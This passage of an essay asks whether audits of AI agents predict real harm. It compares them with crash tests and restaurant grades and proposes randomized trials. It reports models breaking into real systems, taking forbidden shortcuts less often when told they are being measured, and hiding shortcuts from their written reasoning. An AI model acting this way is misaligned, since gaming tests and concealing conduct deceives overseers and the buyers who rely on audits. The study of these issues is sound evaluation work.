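| Mythos 5 | 59% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | Yes, in an early version |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | No |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | No |
| Opus 5 | 15% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | No |

When each of the three models that had an incident is compared with each of the five that didn't, the model with the incident has the higher rate in 12 of 15 pairs. A valid test should produce a difference in this direction, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good about one time in eight. The newest models also had less time to cause an incident, and Anthropic designed the test with the incidents in mind.

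A third test was much less informative. It was a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, in which the target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. All eight models scored a perfect 0%, including the three that had broken into other real systems. A buyer who saw only this result would have thought Mythos 5 was as safe as Mythos 5.1.

Small differences in a score can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries and one without. The version without the extra training did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

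### Models that suspect a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that somebody may be testing it. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost American levels within a few months.

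Most tests are easy for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% is not the share of results that are wrong. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for leaving this effect unclear. Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little indication of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

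A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut on one task. The rate was 34% normally and 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. If it held more widely, a test whose instructions mentioned that it measured behavior would understate the newer model's failure rate by a factor of almost five.

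Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly justified its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated, so some of its bad behavior in tests might not occur in ordinary work. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

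An auditor can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Models suspected a test much less often in UK AISI's simulated workplace for coding agents than with an earlier tool. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed raised about as little suspicion as real ones. Realistic tests should be easier to write for Larkfield's agent than for a frontier model facing an invented catastrophe, since a realistic message about a late sofa looks the same whether a customer or an auditor wrote it.

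### A better number and a worse system

A measure can also improve while the thing it should track gets worse, especially once somebody trains or manages toward the measure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accidental example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

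An auditor who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though the model had become harder to check because its reasoning revealed less of what it did. Larkfield's refunds don't have this problem because the auditor checks them in the payment log, but it is more likely to affect audits of faults that leave no such record.

### Crash-test ratings and deaths

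Car safety ratings show that a test score can predict harm. The US government's road safety agency has crashed new cars into a barrier since the late 1970s and published the results. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, compared the two drivers in real head-on collisions between a car with a good result and one with a poor result. After allowing for factors such as the cars' weights, the driver of the car with the good result was 20 to 25% less likely to die. Because both cars were in the same crash, it hardly matters whether careful people buy safer cars.

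The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) compared drivers whose cars had been hit on the driver's side, allowing for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The risk of death was 49% lower in cars rated Marginal than in cars rated Poor, 64% lower in those rated Acceptable and 70% lower in those rated Good. The institute was checking its own ratings, but deaths are hard to miscount, and outsiders can get much of the same data.

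Even these tests lost some of their value as manufacturers learned to pass them. By the late 2000s most new cars did well in the institute's main frontal test, yet people still died in these cars, often in crashes that involved only the front corner. The institute added a test of the driver's-side corner in 2012, and only 3 of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened that corner. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with a Good rating on the driver's side, only one performed at the same level. An AI vendor that fixes only the faults revealed by the auditor's test set would produce the same pattern.

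### Restaurant grades and illness

The evidence for restaurant inspections is much weaker. *Results of Routine Restaurant Inspections Can Predict Outbreaks of Foodborne Illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants in the Seattle area that had outbreaks with 56 that did not. The restaurants with outbreaks had an average inspection score of 83.8 out of 100, against 90.9 for the others. Restaurants with poor scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak. Those that had kept risky foods at the wrong temperature were about ten times as likely, so this one violation was more strongly associated with outbreaks than a poor overall score was.

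*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) found no such link in a much larger set of 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Restaurants with outbreaks had about the same average scores as the rest. One reason may be that inspectors scored so differently, with individual averages from 69 to 92. Another may be that none of the 12 most common violations was a critical food safety hazard.

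Publishing the grades might reduce illness even if the scores predict it poorly, since restaurants may clean up to avoid a bad grade. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and the result became a standard argument for public grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the effect disappeared with better data. Admissions would have fallen anyway, because a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Neighboring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit.

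Grades also change how inspectors score. In New York City, a restaurant with up to 13 violation points gets an A and one with 14 gets a B. Ho (2012) showed in *Fudging the Nudge* that scores cluster just inside the limit for an A, with far fewer just outside. Inspectors who want to avoid a dispute can overlook a small violation. Some owners may also do exactly enough to pass, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop between 13 and 14 points. The auditors in Gujarat likewise reported many readings just below the legal limit.

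This clustering weakens the score where buyers rely on it most, because a restaurant with an A and 13 points may be no cleaner than one with a B and 14. A certification body for AI agents could check for the same clustering. If the pass mark allows one failure in 500 conversations, and many agents have exactly one failure but hardly any have two, someone should regrade a sample of the conversations.

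### What AI audits share with each system

| Feature | Crash tests | Restaurant inspections | Audits of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of test and harm | High: the test is a crash | Mixed: many violations rarely make anyone ill | High for refunds; low for rare break-ins |
| Change after the test | Little: the car's structure stays the same | Considerable: staff and food change daily | Considerable: vendors change models and instructions |
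| Consistency of scoring | High: instruments measure the forces | Low: inspectors differ widely | High with a payment log; lower when a model grades conversations |
| Record of later harm | Nearly complete for deaths | Poor: most food poisoning goes unreported | Poor, except where the agent's actions leave a log |
| Reaction to being tested | None in a crash | Staff see the inspector | Models often suspect a test |

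For most faults, AI audits look more like restaurant inspections than crash tests. Wrongful refunds are the main exception in the Larkfield example, because the payment log records them both during the test and afterward. It makes sense to start with wrongful refunds, because if audit scores predict anything, they should predict those.

Tests of computer-controlled products can lack the advantages of a crash test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People had programmed those cars to cheat. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, but the buyer is still misled.

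### A study that could be done now

Kahane's comparison of two cars in one crash suggests a practical design. A shop that is choosing between two agents could send each incoming customer to one of them at random. Both agents would then face the same mix of customers, and nobody would need to adjust for how or where companies use them. A study could work as follows:

1. Recruit about 20 shops that are each considering two agents with different audit scores, and record the scores before the trial begins.
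2. Agree on what counts as harm, such as a wrongful refund or a disclosed address, and how serious each kind is.
3. Split the customers at random for a month or more, with the same spending limits for both agents. Keep the versions fixed, or record every change.
4. Have a separate team check all refunds and a random sample of conversations without knowing which agent handled them.
5. Count how often the agent with the higher score did less harm, and whether a bigger gap in scores went with a bigger gap in harm.

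One month at a shop of Larkfield's size would be enough to compare two agents on wrongful refunds. With 50,000 conversations each, an agent that grants wrongful refunds in 0.16% of conversations would grant about 80, and one with half that rate about 40, a difference far larger than chance normally produces. Across the shops, a useless score would have about a 2% chance of favoring the better agent in at least 15 of 20 pairs. Leaked addresses are rarer, so comparing agents on them would take longer or need more shops.

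The researchers should also compare the score with a cheaper forecast based on each agent's failure rate in real use during the previous quarter. OpenAI's results suggest that this forecast is hard to improve on when little has changed. If adding the audit score doesn't make it more accurate, shops could save money by checking their own logs carefully and hiring an auditor mainly for new agents and major changes.

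Researchers would need a second trial to find out whether auditing itself reduces harm. A certification body with a waiting list could choose at random which vendors it audits first, then compare their incident rates with those of the vendors still waiting. Both groups would need the same logging from the first day; otherwise, the audited vendors would probably find and report more of their own incidents. The Gujarat trial showed that researchers can randomize audit arrangements with a regulator's help.

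Neither design works for catastrophic risks, since no one can wait for enough disasters to compare frontier developers. Researchers could instead study less serious warning signs, such as attempts to leave a sandbox or get around a restriction during a company's internal work. Developers would have to agree on what counts as an attempt, search their records equally thoroughly and report the number of runs as well as attempts. Outside evaluators could then check whether a model's score before release predicted its rate of attempts over the following quarter.
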